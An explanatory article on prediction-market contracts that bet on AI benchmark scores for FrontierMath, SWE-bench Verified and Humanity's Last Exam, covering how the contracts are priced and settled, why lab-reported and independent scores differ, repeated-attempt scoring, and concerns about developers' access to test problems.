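# Prediction markets on AI benchmark scores: how contracts on FrontierMath, SWE-bench and Humanity's Last Exam were priced and settled

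## How a contract on a benchmark score works

In a prediction market, people trade contracts that pay out if a stated event happens. Traders buy when they think the event is more likely than the current price implies and sell when they think it is less likely, so the price serves as an estimate of the event's probability. Between 2023 and 2026, traders used these markets to bet on AI benchmarks, which are fixed sets of problems that researchers use to compare AI models. The basic bet is a threshold contract, which pays if a model reaches a stated score on a named benchmark by a stated date.

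Manifold's *Will an AI score over 80% on FrontierMath Benchmark in 2025* was one of these. Manifold is a site where users bet play money, mana (M), and FrontierMath is a set of very hard mathematics problems from Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress. The contract drew 115 traders and about M130,000 of bets, and it settled NO on 1 January 2026. It was not close. The best FrontierMath score of 2025 was 40.7%, according to Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?*

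Well before settlement, when 67 traders had joined, the contract stood at 31% on Manifold. At that price, 100 YES shares cost about M31 (slightly more in practice, since buying pushes the price up). Each share pays M1 if the event happens and nothing otherwise, so the buyer stood to gain M69 or lose M31. The opposite bet, 100 NO shares, cost about M69 and would have returned M100. Someone who puts the true probability at *p* expects to make *p* − 0.31 on each YES share, so anyone with *p* above 31% has a reason to buy. This is why traders read the price as a probability. Traders can also sell before settlement. When 84 traders had joined, the price was 20%, and a buyer who had paid 31% could have sold at a loss of about M11 per 100 shares instead of losing the full M31.

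Traders on Manifold can also leave standing offers, called limit orders. One trader in this contract offered M10,000 for NO at 40%. A NO share costs M0.60 at that price, so the offer covered roughly 16,700 shares, and YES buyers would have had to spend about M6,700 to fill it before the price could rise above 40%. In a market this size, one confident trader can hold the price down for some time.

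Settlement is the decision on which side gets paid. This contract's description contained only Epoch AI's launch announcement for FrontierMath. It didn't specify a version of the test or a resolution source, which is the person, page or body whose figure decides the outcome. A trader asked in the comments whether official Epoch results or outside claims would count. The answer made no difference because the best score was half the threshold. If a company had announced 81% from its own test run in December, the outcome would have depended on the answer, and whoever had the power to settle the contract would have had to decide whether that score counted.

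### The platforms and who settles on each

On Manifold, the person who created a market usually settles it. Creators may use their own judgment, and the site's moderators overturn their decisions only in exceptional circumstances. A creator can also settle a yes/no market at a percentage if the answer seems to lie between yes and no. Only moderators or staff can cancel a market and return everyone's mana. Users start with M1,000 for free and cannot convert mana to cash, so a bad settlement harms little beyond their standing on the site.

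Metaculus looks similar but has no trading, so its figures are forecasts rather than prices. Users enter a probability, or a distribution over possible scores, and the site publishes a median that gives recent forecasts more weight. Forecasters earn points for accuracy once the question settles. Only Metaculus administrators can settle public questions. Owners can settle their own private questions, but private questions do not count toward anyone's public score. Under the competition rules, Metaculus has sole discretion over the final decision.

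Administrators there can leave a benchmark question unscored by marking it Ambiguous or Annulled. They mark it Ambiguous when the facts are unclear, for instance because the expected data source has vanished, and Annulled when the facts are clear but the question didn't provide for them. If a named source has become defunct or inadequate, administrators look for a functional equivalent by default, unless the question rules that out.

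Polymarket uses real money. A winning token pays $1 and a losing one pays nothing. The company settles most contracts through a procedure called the UMA Optimistic Oracle, which it describes as follows. Anyone can propose an outcome by posting a bond, typically $750. Others then have two hours to dispute it by posting a bond of the same size. If nobody does, the proposal is accepted and the proposer gets the bond back with a reward. A dispute opens a second round of proposals, and a second dispute leads to a vote by holders of UMA, a cryptocurrency. They debate for 24 to 48 hours and vote for about another 48, so a contested contract takes four to six days in all. Polymarket can publicly clarify the rules during this process but cannot change the question's basic intent.

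Astral Codex Ten's *Mantic Monday*, a blog column on prediction markets, explains that voters have a financial reason to be honest, because those on the losing side forfeit their stake to the winners. Everyone therefore tries to vote with the majority, and the truth is the most obvious answer for a majority to agree on. The column reports one real breakdown, over whether Ukraine had agreed to a minerals deal with the United States. Holders of YES pushed for a vote while Polymarket's staff were away. With two minutes left, an employee posted that the answer should be NO, but the company switched to YES after seeing which way the vote was going. The column also warns against reading much into such stories, since Polymarket settles about a thousand markets a month.

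Kalshi is an American exchange that also deals in real money. The Commodity Futures Trading Commission's *Order Staying Emergency Rule Filed by KalshiEX LLC* (2026) calls it a designated contract market, the status under which the commission regulates futures exchanges. Kalshi settles its own contracts. According to its *Market Outcomes*, the company applies each contract's written terms to data from the source the contract names, and its *Market FAQs* adds that Kalshi's markets team finalizes the result before winners are paid. The trade publication DeFi Rate's *How Kalshi and Polymarket Settle Event Contracts (and Disputes)* reports that the rulebook provides for an Outcome Review Committee, drawn from the board, for disputed or ambiguous cases.

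Kalshi's terms are much tighter than a typical Manifold description. Its *CODINGMODEL* terms, for example, cover a bet on which company has the top-ranked model for coding on LiveBench, another AI benchmark, rather than on whether a score reaches a threshold. The terms make LiveBench the sole source and use its ranking at 10:00 a.m. Eastern time on the stated date, ignoring later revisions. If companies tie for first, they split the $1.

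Benchmark scores get revised, so a contract can settle on a figure that is later corrected. Astral Codex Ten describes this happening with a Kalshi contract on the television audience for the Oscars. The *New York Times* published a figure within minutes and a higher, correct one the next day, but Kalshi paid on the first.

### Forms of contract

The opening example is the simplest form, a single yes/no threshold. A ladder is a set of such contracts on the same benchmark and date with rising thresholds. Manifold's *Humanity's Last Exam score in 2025?* was a ladder of five contracts on a broad academic test described below. The table shows their prices on an unrecorded date in 2025. Subtracting each contract's price from the price at the next lower threshold gives the probability that the score lands between the two thresholds.

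| Rung | Price on Manifold | Range | Implied probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| | | 10% or below | 1.1% |
| Above 10% | 98.9% | 10–25% | 5.9% |
| Above 25% | 93% | 25–50% | 38% |
| Above 50% | 55% | 50–75% | 37% |
| Above 75% | 18% | 75–90% | 12% |
| Above 90% | 6% | Above 90% | 6% |

Weighting the midpoint of each range by its probability gives an expected top score of about 54%, close to the 53.8% that Manifold displayed. The prices have to fall as the thresholds rise. If "above 75%" cost more than "above 50%", a trader could buy YES on "above 50%" and NO on "above 75%" for less than 1 in total, and the pair would pay at least 1 whatever the score.

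A bucket market prices the ranges directly. Manifold's *What will be the best AI performance on Humanity's Last Exam* divided the possible scores into bands such as 0–10% and 10–20%, and exactly one band could win. A score exactly on a boundary counts toward the higher band. A trader pointed out in the comments that 0–10% was already impossible and asked for it to settle, but the site could not close one band early. With a ladder, the lower rungs can in principle pay out as soon as a model clears them.

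The last form of contract fixes the score and leaves the date open. Manifold's *Before what year will AI achieve 85% or higher score* used this form for FrontierMath. At some point before 2026, its prices were 4% for 1 January 2026, 17% for 2027, 49% for 2028, 9% for 2029, 12% for 2030 and 10% for 2035. These prices sum to about 100% and don't rise with each date, as they would if "before 2028" included "before 2027", so each must cover only the period since the previous date. On that reading, traders gave a 70% chance of a score of at least 85% by the start of 2028. The list of options wrongly omitted the possibility that no AI would reach 85% by 2035, which probably no trader had ruled out.

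Metaculus also has questions on which forecasters spread probability over a continuous range of scores. One of these, *What will be the best performance on FrontierMath by December 31st 2025?*, had 22 forecasters. This format gives the same kind of information as a bucket market with very narrow bands.

### The three tests

FrontierMath problems are original research-level questions. A typical one takes a specialist several hours, and the hardest take several days. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* puts the current total at 338, after a correction in June 2026 that also removed 12 problems. The base set, Tiers 1–3, has 295 problems and the harder Tier 4 has 43. A model may reason at length and run Python code, and it must submit a short Python function that returns the answer, often a whole number or an algebraic expression. A correct answer earns one point, with no credit for proofs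 or partial progress. Epoch AI runs the test itself and has published only twelve problems, ten from the base set and two from Tier 4. Its reported scores normally cover only the unpublished problems, so one problem is worth about 2.4 percentage points on Tier 4 and about a third of a percentage point on Tiers 1–3. OpenAI paid for the test's development and has exclusive access to part of it.

SWE-bench tests software repair, using tasks that Carlos Jimenez and colleagues built from real bug reports and feature requests in 12 open-source Python projects. As OpenAI's *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* (2024) explains, the model gets the text of the report and the project's code, and must edit the code to fix the problem. The edit is then checked with automatic tests hidden from the model. It must pass both the tests that failed before the human fix and those that passed before and after it.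 Some tasks were nearly impossible, such as one that required a warning message in exact wording that did not appear in the report. OpenAI therefore hired 93 developers to screen 1,699 of the original tasks, with three people on each, and removed 68.3% of them.

SWE-bench Verified is a set of 500 tasks that passed a screening. The issue reports, fixes and tests are public, and anyone can run the benchmark, including the companies whose models it measures. Epoch AI, an independent tester, uses only 484 of the tasks because the other 16 do not run reliably on its machines. Its *SWE-bench Verified* estimates that 5–10% of the tasks contain errors even after the screening.

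Humanity's Last Exam is a broad academic test from the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit, and Scale AI, a data company. Nearly 1,000 experts contributed questions, about a tenth of which require looking at an image as well as reading text, according to Manifold. The early count was 3,000 questions, which several contracts repeat, but Stanford AIMS Lab's *Humanity's Last Exam* gives 2,500. Each answer is either right or wrong. Some questions are multiple choice, and others require an exact answer. One of these, judging from the models' replies, asks which grouping of five incense sticks stands for chapter 39 of *The Tale of Genji* in a Japanese parlor game. Access to the question text is restricted, and the Stanford lab publishes answers without it. Scale AI keeps a leaderboard of results. Traders on Manifold discussed a held-out set of questions that developers have not been allowed to see,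 and wondered whether it served only to catch overfitted models and did not count toward the main score.

### What a contract has to fix

A contract on any of these tests must specify which model or system is eligible. "An AI" is too vague, because scores depend heavily on the scaffold (the software, tools and instructions used with a model during the test). OpenAI noted that the same model, GPT-4, scored anywhere from 2.7% to 28.3% on a smaller version of SWE-bench depending on its scaffold. Manifold's *Will any AI model score >80% on Epoch's Frontier Math Benchmark*, a stricter version of the opening contract, required a single run without human help. Manifold's *Top FrontierMath score in 2025?* allowed systems to run for a week or more, but excluded anything experts would consider cheating.

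A contract also needs to specify the version of the test. OpenAI's GPT-4o scored 16% on the original SWE-bench and 33.2% on Verified, so a contract with a 30% threshold could settle either way depending on the version. The stricter of the two similar FrontierMath contracts required the full test, not a subset. *Top FrontierMath score in 2025?* also specified that if Epoch AI changed the benchmark significantly, the version most comparable to the old one would count. Few of the contract descriptions cover such changes.

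Contracts on the same test differ most in which source they accept for the score. The stricter of two nearly identical FrontierMath contracts accepted only scores that Epoch AI had reported or acknowledged. Polymarket's contract on a 90% score took Epoch AI as its primary source but also allowed a consensus of credible reporting, according to the market tracker Accrue's *AI model scores ≥ 90% on FrontierMath Benchmark in 2025?* For Humanity's Last Exam, Accrue's *Will an Anthropic Claude model score at least 55%* shows that Polymarket relied on Scale AI's leaderboard, while Octagon AI's *Highest score on Humanity's Last Exam before Dec 31, 2026?* (2026) describes a contract that depends on a site run by the Center for AI Safety. If the two sites report different scores, the contracts can settle in contradictory ways even though each follows its own rules.

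Relying on a narrow source is also risky, because the contract pays on what the source shows even if it is wrong. Astral Codex Ten describes a Polymarket contract on whether Russia would capture a Ukrainian town, which was settled using a research institute's maps. Hours before settlement, the map showed the town under Russian control. Polymarket paid YES, and the false advance then disappeared from the map. The institute said it had not approved the edit. A leaderboard maintained by one company could also show a false score, whether by mistake or deliberately.

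The deadline can apply to the test run or to its publication. Polymarket's contracts on Claude, the model family of the AI company Anthropic, required the leaderboard to list the score by 11:59 p.m. Eastern time on 30 June 2026, so a passing score from June that appeared on the page in July would not count. Manifold's ladder on the same exam used the highest score achieved by 31 December 2025, so a December run that Scale AI posted in January would seem to count. The difference matters because companies often release models shortly before the end of a quarter or year, and outside testers need time to run them.

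## Which reported score settles a contract

An AI model can have several legitimate scores on the same test. When OpenAI released o3-mini, a small reasoning model, on 31 January 2025, it reported three scores on SWE-bench Verified: 39% with an open-source scaffold called Agentless, 48.9% in the main chart and 61% with the company's internal tools (OpenAI, 2025). A contract on that model with a 50% threshold would have paid YES or NO depending on which score the person settling it picked.

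### Why the scores differ

The scaffold explains much of the spread between those figures, though perhaps not all of it, since OpenAI's *o3-mini system card* notes that the 61% came from an unfinished version of the model. Tools also affect scores. OpenAI's ChatGPT agent solved 14 FrontierMath problems that no other model had solved in any run Epoch AI had collected. Epoch AI's *Less than 70% of FrontierMath is within reach for today's models* (2025) attributes this to web search, which none of the other models had. Some of the problems require adapting obscure knowledge that a search can find.

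Reported scores also differ because of the computing budget. Epoch AI used to cut a model off after 100,000 tokens (the word fragments that models read and write) on each problem. OpenAI's GPT-5 scored 25% under that limit and 29% when Epoch AI raised it to a million, the current limit. A model tested today can therefore use more tokens than one tested in early 2025. The same change can also help one model more than another. OpenAI (2025) reported that a longer context, which lets a model consider more text at once, raised o4-mini's score on SWE-bench by about 3% and o3's by less than 1%.

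Testers also leave out tasks. OpenAI ran all of these models on 477 of the 500 SWE-bench Verified tasks because the other 23 did not work on its systems. A score of 61% on 477 tasks means about 291 were solved, which would be 58% if the missing tasks counted as failures.

Finally, a reported score depends partly on luck. Epoch AI tested GPT-5 Pro twice on the hardest FrontierMath problems, once by hand in the web app and once on its usual scaffold. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4* reports that the model solved six problems each time, but not the same six. The GPT-5 runs on Tiers 1–3 give a rough estimate of how much scores vary by chance on those tiers. If a model solves a problem with probability *p*, a second attempt raises the chance of at least one success by *p*(1 − *p*), which is also the variance of a single attempt. The average gain from a second attempt was 5.4 percentage points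 over 290 problems, so the score of one full run has a standard deviation of about √(0.054/290), or 1.4 percentage points. A contract whose threshold is one point from a model's expected score could therefore easily settle either way.

### Lab-reported and independent scores

A benchmark score is lab-reported if it comes from the company that built the model and independent if it comes from anyone else. OpenAI's o3 has both kinds on FrontierMath. OpenAI announced a score of about 25% in December 2024, months before it released the model. The highest score in Epoch AI's own tests of o3 is about 18.7%, according to its review of the 2025 forecasts. A contract with a 20% threshold would pay YES on OpenAI's figure and NO on Epoch AI's.

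Epoch AI's first result was lower still, at around 10% according to Dataconomy. Epoch AI published it on 18 April 2025, two days after the model's release (Crouse, 2025, *OpenAI's o3*). The lower result doesn't mean that OpenAI invented the 25%, which its chief research officer, Mark Chen, had said came from "aggressive test-time compute settings", meaning that the model used an unusual amount of computation on each question. OpenAI had also published a lower score that roughly matched Epoch AI's. The o3 that the public received was a different version, tuned for chat and run with less computation than the one OpenAI had tested in December.

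A company can also decline to publish a score. Manifold's *What will be o3's score on FrontierMath?* was a bucket market that depended on the score OpenAI claimed after releasing o3. The creator excluded the December figure because the final model might do much better. OpenAI then released o3 without a FrontierMath score. Under the market's description, the creator would use their own judgment if OpenAI gave no score within two weeks. The creator disliked relying on Epoch AI's 10%, since Epoch's scores ran well below OpenAI's and the two were not comparable, but reasoned that o3 had probably not improved much since December. The market settled on "less than 30%" on 14 May 2025. OpenAI's December figure and Epoch's 10% both fell in that range, so either would have produced the same settlement.

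### How o3-mini settled the over-30% contracts

OpenAI's o3-mini announcement also reported that, with high reasoning effort and a Python tool, the model solved over 32% of FrontierMath problems on its first attempt, including more than 28% of the hardest group. OpenAI called these numbers provisional. The announcement's chart showed separate results without the tool.

Manifold's *Will an AI achieve >30% performance on the FrontierMath benchmark before 2026?* settled YES the same day. Its rules accepted a score above 30.0% from any fully automated method and listed blog posts among the credible reports that could count. The creator could reject invalid results, such as those from a model trained on the test. OpenAI's announcement met these terms, which did not require the score to be final or confirmed by anyone else.

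A smaller contract, Manifold's *Will an AI score over 30% on FrontierMath Benchmark in 2025*, took longer to settle. It had no settlement rules, only Epoch AI's launch announcement for the test. A trader pointed to the 32% and asked the creator to settle. Later a trader called in the site's moderators, and the contract settled YES on 20 February. Another trader asked whether anyone was running the evaluations consistently, since OpenAI reported a score of 5.8% with one attempt for an older model, o1-mini, while the original FrontierMath paper had put it below 2%.

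Epoch AI's own test of o3-mini at high effort gave 11%, about a third of OpenAI's figure. In *Don't over-update on FrontierMath results* (2025), David Matolcsi, a former mathematics Olympiad medalist, quotes Epoch AI's guesses that OpenAI used a stronger scaffold, more computation, or a different set of problems from the full set Epoch AI had used. Epoch AI also found that o3-mini at medium effort did much better on the easiest problems than on the rest, whereas OpenAI's score for the hardest group was close to its overall score. Elliot Glazer, Epoch AI's lead mathematician, replied to Matolcsi that OpenAI had let the model reason for far longer than ordinary users could, and that the model often caught its own mistakes in that time. That makes extra computation the best-supported explanation, at least for a large part of the gap.

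Both over-30% contracts would also have paid YES on independent scores, because Epoch AI's best result for 2025 was 40.7%. But as of 17 October 2025, the best single run that Epoch AI had seen was 29%, so accepting OpenAI's figure brought the payout forward by more than eight months. Accepting it would have changed the outcome of a similar contract with a deadline of 30 June 2025 from NO to YES.

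Manifold also had a bucket market on the best FrontierMath score of 2025, but its resolution source was AI Digest, a website that had run a survey of AI forecasts for the year. After the o3-mini announcement, Manifold settled the market in the top bucket, 30–100%, apparently without waiting for AI Digest to rule. A replacement market with finer buckets stayed open, and in late October 2025 its lowest bucket, 0–35%, had a probability of 57%.

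### The traders' argument

In the comments on the replacement market, a user called bens asked why the older market had already settled. Bayesian, the user who had created the first of the two over-30% contracts, replied that AI Digest, not Epoch AI, was the source, and that its criteria seemed to allow OpenAI's result. Bayesian added that Manifold would probably have to "unresolve" the older market if AI Digest rejected the result. This proved unnecessary because AI Digest's final figure was also above 30%. There is no sign that Manifold reversed any of the settlements described here or that anyone formally disputed them.

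The two then argued about whether lab-reported scores should count at all. Bens thought companies had a strong incentive to inflate them and could do so by publishing only the tests that went well, working out what the private problems looked like and training for them, or rerunning a test many times and keeping the best result. Bens considered even an honest score useless if the company had measured it under conditions that no other model got. Bens compared this to taking the SAT with unlimited time and internet access, which might produce an accurate score but not one that could be compared with another student's.

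Bayesian was about 95% sure that the 32% was genuine. Bayesian considered it malpractice to pick the best of ten runs after seeing the grades, but thought that a model comparing dozens of its own attempts and revising its answer, without seeing the solution, was just a more expensive system. Bayesian also pointed out that training on reverse-engineered problems could not explain the gap between the two figures, because it would raise a model's score in Epoch AI's tests as well. And if a better scaffold made AI more useful in practice, Bayesian argued, forecasters should care about the whole system.

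Bayesian has the better case on the facts of o3-mini. If its runs varied as much as GPT-5's did, the best of ten would beat the average by only about 2 points, so cherry-picking whole runs can't explain a gap of 21. Glazer's account of long reasoning also fits a real result from an expensive setup. But bens was right that the number is a poor basis for comparing models, and the public couldn't reproduce it. A contract on "any fully-automated computer method" is a bet on systems, so the 32% should count. A contract on which company's model is best needs scores measured in the same way.

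The dispute had little direct effect on the replacement market, because scores of 32% and 11% both fall in the 0–35% bucket. But traders needed to know whether a higher lab-reported score in November or December would count. On that question, Bayesian referred bens to comments by Eli Lifland, the forecaster responsible for AI Digest's rulings.

### Several attempts at each problem

If a model solves a problem with probability *p*, the chance that at least one of *k* independent attempts succeeds is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*k*. OpenAI's *Competitive Programming with Large Reasoning Models* (2025) reports that 116 of o3's 1,162 sampled solutions to one programming problem were correct, or about 10%. At that rate, the chance of at least one correct solution in ten attempts is 65%.

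Pass@k is more generous than some other uses of repeated attempts because the grader picks out the correct attempt. A tester can instead average the attempts to get a more precise estimate of pass@1, the score with one attempt. The system can also submit its most common answer. This majority vote can raise the score, but it is taken without access to the answer key.

AI Digest's rules barred pass@k on FrontierMath, on the grounds that a mathematician normally has to commit to one answer. It applied the same principle to SWE-bench Verified. Its May 2025 update, *How 2025 AI Forecasts Fared So Far*, excluded the 71.7% that OpenAI had announced for o3, which it described as the best of five attempts. AI Digest reasoned that software engineers can't check their work against the hidden tests. The update listed 70% as the best valid score.

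This was probably a misreading, since "five tries" is easy to mistake for pass@5. OpenAI's paper on competitive programming states that all models got five tries at each SWE-bench task, and it places an early version of o3 22.8 percentage points above o1, which is consistent with the 71.7%. But according to the o3-mini system card, OpenAI's standard SWE-bench setup averaged the five tries to estimate pass@1. The card gives the same reason as AI Digest for preferring pass@1, that the model should not know the tests in advance. The card was not written about the o3 announcement, so it doesn't confirm that the 71.7% was calculated this way.

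OpenAI's method raises scores slightly because it averages only over attempts that produced a change to the code. If a model makes five attempts at a task, of which two pass, one fails and two produce no change, OpenAI's method gives it 67% for that task. A plain average gives 40%, and pass@5 gives 100%.

Epoch AI's later review of the survey, written jointly with AI Digest and Lifland's group, the AI Futures Project, lists 71.7% as the state of the art after o3. AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* likewise uses 72% as its starting point. So the same circle of people who rejected the score in May used it as a baseline after the year ended. Whether the score counted did not affect the final ruling of 80.9%, but it would have mattered for a contract on whether a model would pass 71% by May 2025.

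### The ChatGPT agent result and Polymarket's exclusion

FrontierMath had a much clearer case of pass@k. OpenAI ran ChatGPT agent on the test 16 times, and Epoch AI graded the answers. The table uses Epoch AI's figures for the private problems in Tiers 1–3 to compare those runs with Epoch AI's own runs of GPT-5.

| Attempts per problem | ChatGPT agent | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 27% | 29% |
| 2 | 34% | 35% |
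| 4 | 40% | 39% |
| 8 | 45% | 43% |
| 16 | 49% | 45% |

ChatGPT agent would have missed a 30% threshold if scored on one attempt, but over four attempts it solved 117 of 290 problems, just enough to pass 40%. Counting every problem solved in any run of any model that Epoch AI had on file gave 57%, far above any single system's score.

A trader soon posted the 49% score under *Top FrontierMath score in 2025?*, the Manifold contract that accepted any score backed by a rough consensus of AI experts. The contract's rules didn't mention repeated attempts, so someone could have argued for either 27% or 49%.

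Polymarket specified which scores would count in its contract on whether any of Google's Gemini 3 models would reach a stated score by 31 January 2026. According to the terms reproduced by Struct, a site that tracks the platform's trades, the contract settles on Epoch AI's leaderboard for Tiers 1–3, and studies not on the leaderboard don't count. The terms link to an Epoch AI post on X as an example of such a study.

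That post is almost certainly part of the ChatGPT agent announcement. X numbers its posts by time, and going by those numbers, the post Polymarket linked to went up about a second and a half before the one the Manifold trader linked to for the 49%, both on 17 July 2025. Polymarket seems to have wanted to prevent anyone from claiming a payout on a result from 16 attempts, even though that result came from the organization it had named as its source.

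The clause covers more than repeated attempts. Epoch AI sometimes tests a model by hand because its scaffold can't run it. Google's Gemini 2.5 Deep Think scored 29% in one such test, with a single attempt per problem. Epoch AI's *New record on FrontierMath Tier 4* describes another, in which GPT-5.2 Pro scored 31% on the hardest problems after the usual setup kept timing out. If a Gemini 3 model had passed the threshold in a manual test that never reached the leaderboard, the clause would have excluded the result. But the next sentence of the terms allows "a consensus of credible reporting" as a fallback source, so holders of YES and NO could each have cited the terms in their favor.

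### What goes wrong under each rule

Most of these contracts relied on any credible report, a named leaderboard or a named judge. The table shows how three FrontierMath results were treated under each kind of source.

| Result | Any credible report | Epoch AI's own tests | AI Digest |
|---|---|---|---|
| o3, announced December 2024 | 25% | About 10%, later up to 18.7% | 24% |
| o3-mini, January 2025 | 32% | 11% | Not mentioned in its May 2025 update |
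| ChatGPT agent, July 2025 | 27% or 49% | Not on the leaderboard | 49% barred as pass@k |

Accepting any credible report makes a contract quick and easy to settle, but it also makes a YES outcome more likely. One high score settles the contract, and lower scores from other testers can't reopen it. The companies that publish most of these scores benefit from good results, and they choose the test setup and when to publish. A provisional score can also settle a contract early, as o3-mini's did with eleven months left to run.

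A leaderboard tests every model under roughly the same conditions, and the company being tested doesn't control it. Its errors tend to favor NO, because the operator may be slow, may lack access to a new model or may use a scaffold that lowers the model's score. Epoch AI added GPT-5 Pro to its leaderboard only after the model became available through an API. A bug also caused Epoch AI to run GPT-5 at medium reasoning effort instead of high. The corrected scores were 25% for medium and 27% for high, so the error could have wrongly settled a contract with a 26% threshold. Changes in the operator's settings can also push a score past a threshold when the model hasn't changed, as the larger token budget did for GPT-5.

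A judge can correct for all of this, but traders then have to predict the judge's decision as well as the model's score, which can be hard. In the older bucket market, for example, AI Digest's rules counted a score only if the computation cost no more than paying a person to do equally well. A trader on Manifold asked Lifland how the market would settle if it ended on 31 December 2024 with o3's 25% as the latest news. The trader guessed 5–10%, based on the lower of the two scores in OpenAI's chart.

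Lifland estimated that o3 could score at most roughly 16% without costing more than human mathematicians. OpenAI had not published its costs, so he started from a tweet by an Epoch AI employee and estimated that o3 had spent $20 per problem to score 8% and $10,000 to score 25%. He guessed that human mathematicians would cost $200 and $1,000 for the same scores. That made o3 ten times cheaper than a person at 8% and ten times more expensive at 25%. He assumed that the score rises linearly with the logarithm of the cost, which makes the two costs equal about halfway between those scores.

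Lifland then decided that the tweet had probably referred to the total cost, not the cost per problem. With o3's costs revised to $7 and $1,200, the lines cross at about 24%, so his new reading of the tweet moved the hypothetical settlement from the 10–20% bucket to the 20–30% bucket. He acknowledged the uncertainty and said he would ask Epoch AI and OpenAI for details before a real ruling. The 24% figure appears to have been kept, since AI Digest's May update gives it as o3's score.

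AI Digest based its final ruling of 40.7% on Epoch AI's evaluations. That was a reasonable choice, but it meant that forecasters were given a starting point based on OpenAI's tests and then graded on a stricter measure.

The choice of source also affects what a price means. Suppose traders see a 25% chance that an independent tester will find a score above the threshold by the deadline, and a further 15% chance that only a company will report one. The contract is worth 25% if it requires an independent score and 40% if it accepts any credible report. If the description doesn't specify a source, the price should fall in between, depending on what traders expect the creator to decide. Sometimes even the creator is undecided. One question in Manifold's *What will be true of the SOTA AI on the FrontierMath benchmark* was which company would have the best model at the end of 2025. In November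 2025 its creator, again Bayesian, was still unsure whether to use Epoch AI's scores or the highest reported ones. If the two disagreed, Bayesian planned to ask someone uninvolved to decide.

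## Contamination and advance access to the test

Even a correctly measured score can mislead if the model has already seen the test. Contamination is the presence of test questions or answers in a model's training data or in material it can look up during the test. Traders have also worried about developers who have access to a private test or who tune a model to a test's style without using its answers. A rule against cheating covers only some of these cases.

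### What "obvious cheating" covers

Manifold settled its over-30% FrontierMath contract on o3-mini's score. The contract's rules excluded "obvious cheating" and gave only one example, "including the test set in the training data". This rule would void a score if the developer had deliberately trained the model on the answers. It is harder to apply to accidental training, which can happen when a test is built from public material, because companies train models on huge amounts of public text and code. Read literally, the example covers this too, since it doesn't mention intent. But the contamination would hardly be obvious, because outsiders can't inspect the training data.

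A market creator would probably reject a score from a model that had found a posted answer key during the test, but reading a relevant paper is different. Epoch AI allows web search on FrontierMath because the problems are unpublished and looking up mathematics papers is permitted. Epoch AI's *GPT-5.4 set a new record on FrontierMath* reports that GPT-5.4 Pro solved one of the hardest problems after apparently finding a 2011 preprint, unknown to the problem's author, that let it skip much of the intended work. Few people would call that cheating. AI Digest's survey question, which Metaculus hosted and Manifold copied, was stricter and barred internet access unless the humans used for comparison also had it.

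A developer's access to a private test would not void a score under the "obvious cheating" rule, because a company can have the answers without training on them. OpenAI's access to FrontierMath was already publicly known when the creator of the over-30% contract accepted the score OpenAI itself reported for o3-mini.

Tuning is the least likely to void a score. A company could write practice problems that resemble the test, or try many versions of a model on the test and keep the design that does best. Either could raise the score by more than the model's general ability improved, without putting test answers in the training data. A benchmark's creator would have trouble calling this obvious cheating, or even finding out about it.

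### OpenAI's access to FrontierMath

Epoch AI announced FrontierMath in November 2024 without saying that OpenAI had paid for it. The first public acknowledgment came on 20 December, the day OpenAI announced that o3 had scored 25% on the benchmark. *FrontierMath was funded by OpenAI*, a post on the forum LessWrong, then drew attention to the funding and reported that many of the mathematicians who wrote the problems hadn't known about it. Epoch AI replied in the comments that its contract had prevented earlier disclosure and that it should have negotiated harder.

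Epoch AI's *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark* explains that OpenAI commissioned and owns the test's 300 core problems. In the version that Epoch AI used through early 2026, OpenAI had the text of all 290 private problems in Tiers 1–3 and the solutions to 237 of them. It also had 28 of the 48 private Tier 4 problems and their solutions. Epoch AI withheld the rest. Epoch AI says that OpenAI still has access to part of the current version.

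Epoch AI said OpenAI had verbally agreed not to train on the problems. LessWrong commenters urged Epoch AI to get this in writing, although one of the problem writers doubted that anyone could check compliance and noted that people often train on data without realizing it. Other commenters thought the main danger was one that a ban on training would not prevent: a company with the full test could run it on many small trial models to learn which changes help, whereas a company that waits for Epoch AI gets only a final score for each finished model. OpenAI denied using FrontierMath to guide the development of o1 or o3.

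OpenAI's access also gave it an advantage in prediction markets, even without cheating. Elliot Glazer of Epoch AI said OpenAI could test o3 itself because it had the dataset. Epoch AI can't share the problems with anyone else without OpenAI's written permission. If a contract accepted lab-reported scores, an OpenAI model's score could therefore settle it on the day the model was released, while Google and Anthropic normally had to wait for Epoch AI to test their models. This matters most for contracts on which company will have the best score by a deadline.

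### What the held-out problems can show

A model that has memorized solutions should do better on problems whose solutions its developer had than on those that Epoch AI held out. Epoch AI made this comparison in January 2026, after GPT-5.2 Pro solved 15 of the 48 Tier 4 problems. The table includes similar results for two other OpenAI models.

| Model and problems | OpenAI has the solutions | Epoch AI withholds the solutions |
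|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 Pro, Tier 4, solved in either of two runs | 3 of 28 (11%) | 5 of 20 (25%) |
| GPT-5.2 Pro, Tier 4 | 5 of 28 (18%) | 10 of 20 (50%) |
| GPT-5.4 Pro, Tier 4 | 7 of 28 (25%) | 11 of 20 (55%) |
| GPT-5.4 Pro, Tiers 1–3 | 52% of 237 | 42% of 53 |

Epoch AI found no evidence of overfitting in GPT-5.2 Pro's result, and the comparison makes it very unlikely that the model's 31% depended on memorized answers. A Tier 4 contract with a 30% threshold would have paid YES based on the held-out problems alone.

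But GPT-5.2 Pro scored suspiciously higher on the held-out problems. If the two groups of problems were equally hard for the model, chance would produce a gap at least this big, in either direction, only about 3% of the time (by Fisher's exact test). The held-out problems are therefore probably easier, which makes the comparison less reassuring because the difference in difficulty could hide a modest boost from access. A better check would be to give both groups to a model from a company without access and see whether it shows the same gap.

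On Tiers 1–3, GPT-5.4 Pro did better on the problems whose solutions OpenAI had. Epoch AI notes that none of GPT-5.4 Pro's gaps is statistically significant. But the smaller group has only 53 problems, so the gap has a standard error of about 7.6 percentage points, and a real advantage of 10 points would usually go undetected. If the model's true level were 42%, its overall score of 50% would be about 8 points too high, enough to settle a contract the wrong way.

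OpenAI also has the text of those 53 problems, so only their solutions are held out. In *A Harsh Lesson About the World of Tech*, the economist Paul Romer objected that a proper test would use problems nobody at OpenAI had seen. A company with the questions could, for example, pay mathematicians to solve them. The 20 held-out Tier 4 problems are better protected because Epoch AI withholds the questions too, but it still has to send them to OpenAI's servers to test an OpenAI model. The LessWrong commenters disagreed about whether a company would search its logs for test questions.

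None of these comparisons can detect tuning to the test's style, which would raise scores on both groups of problems.

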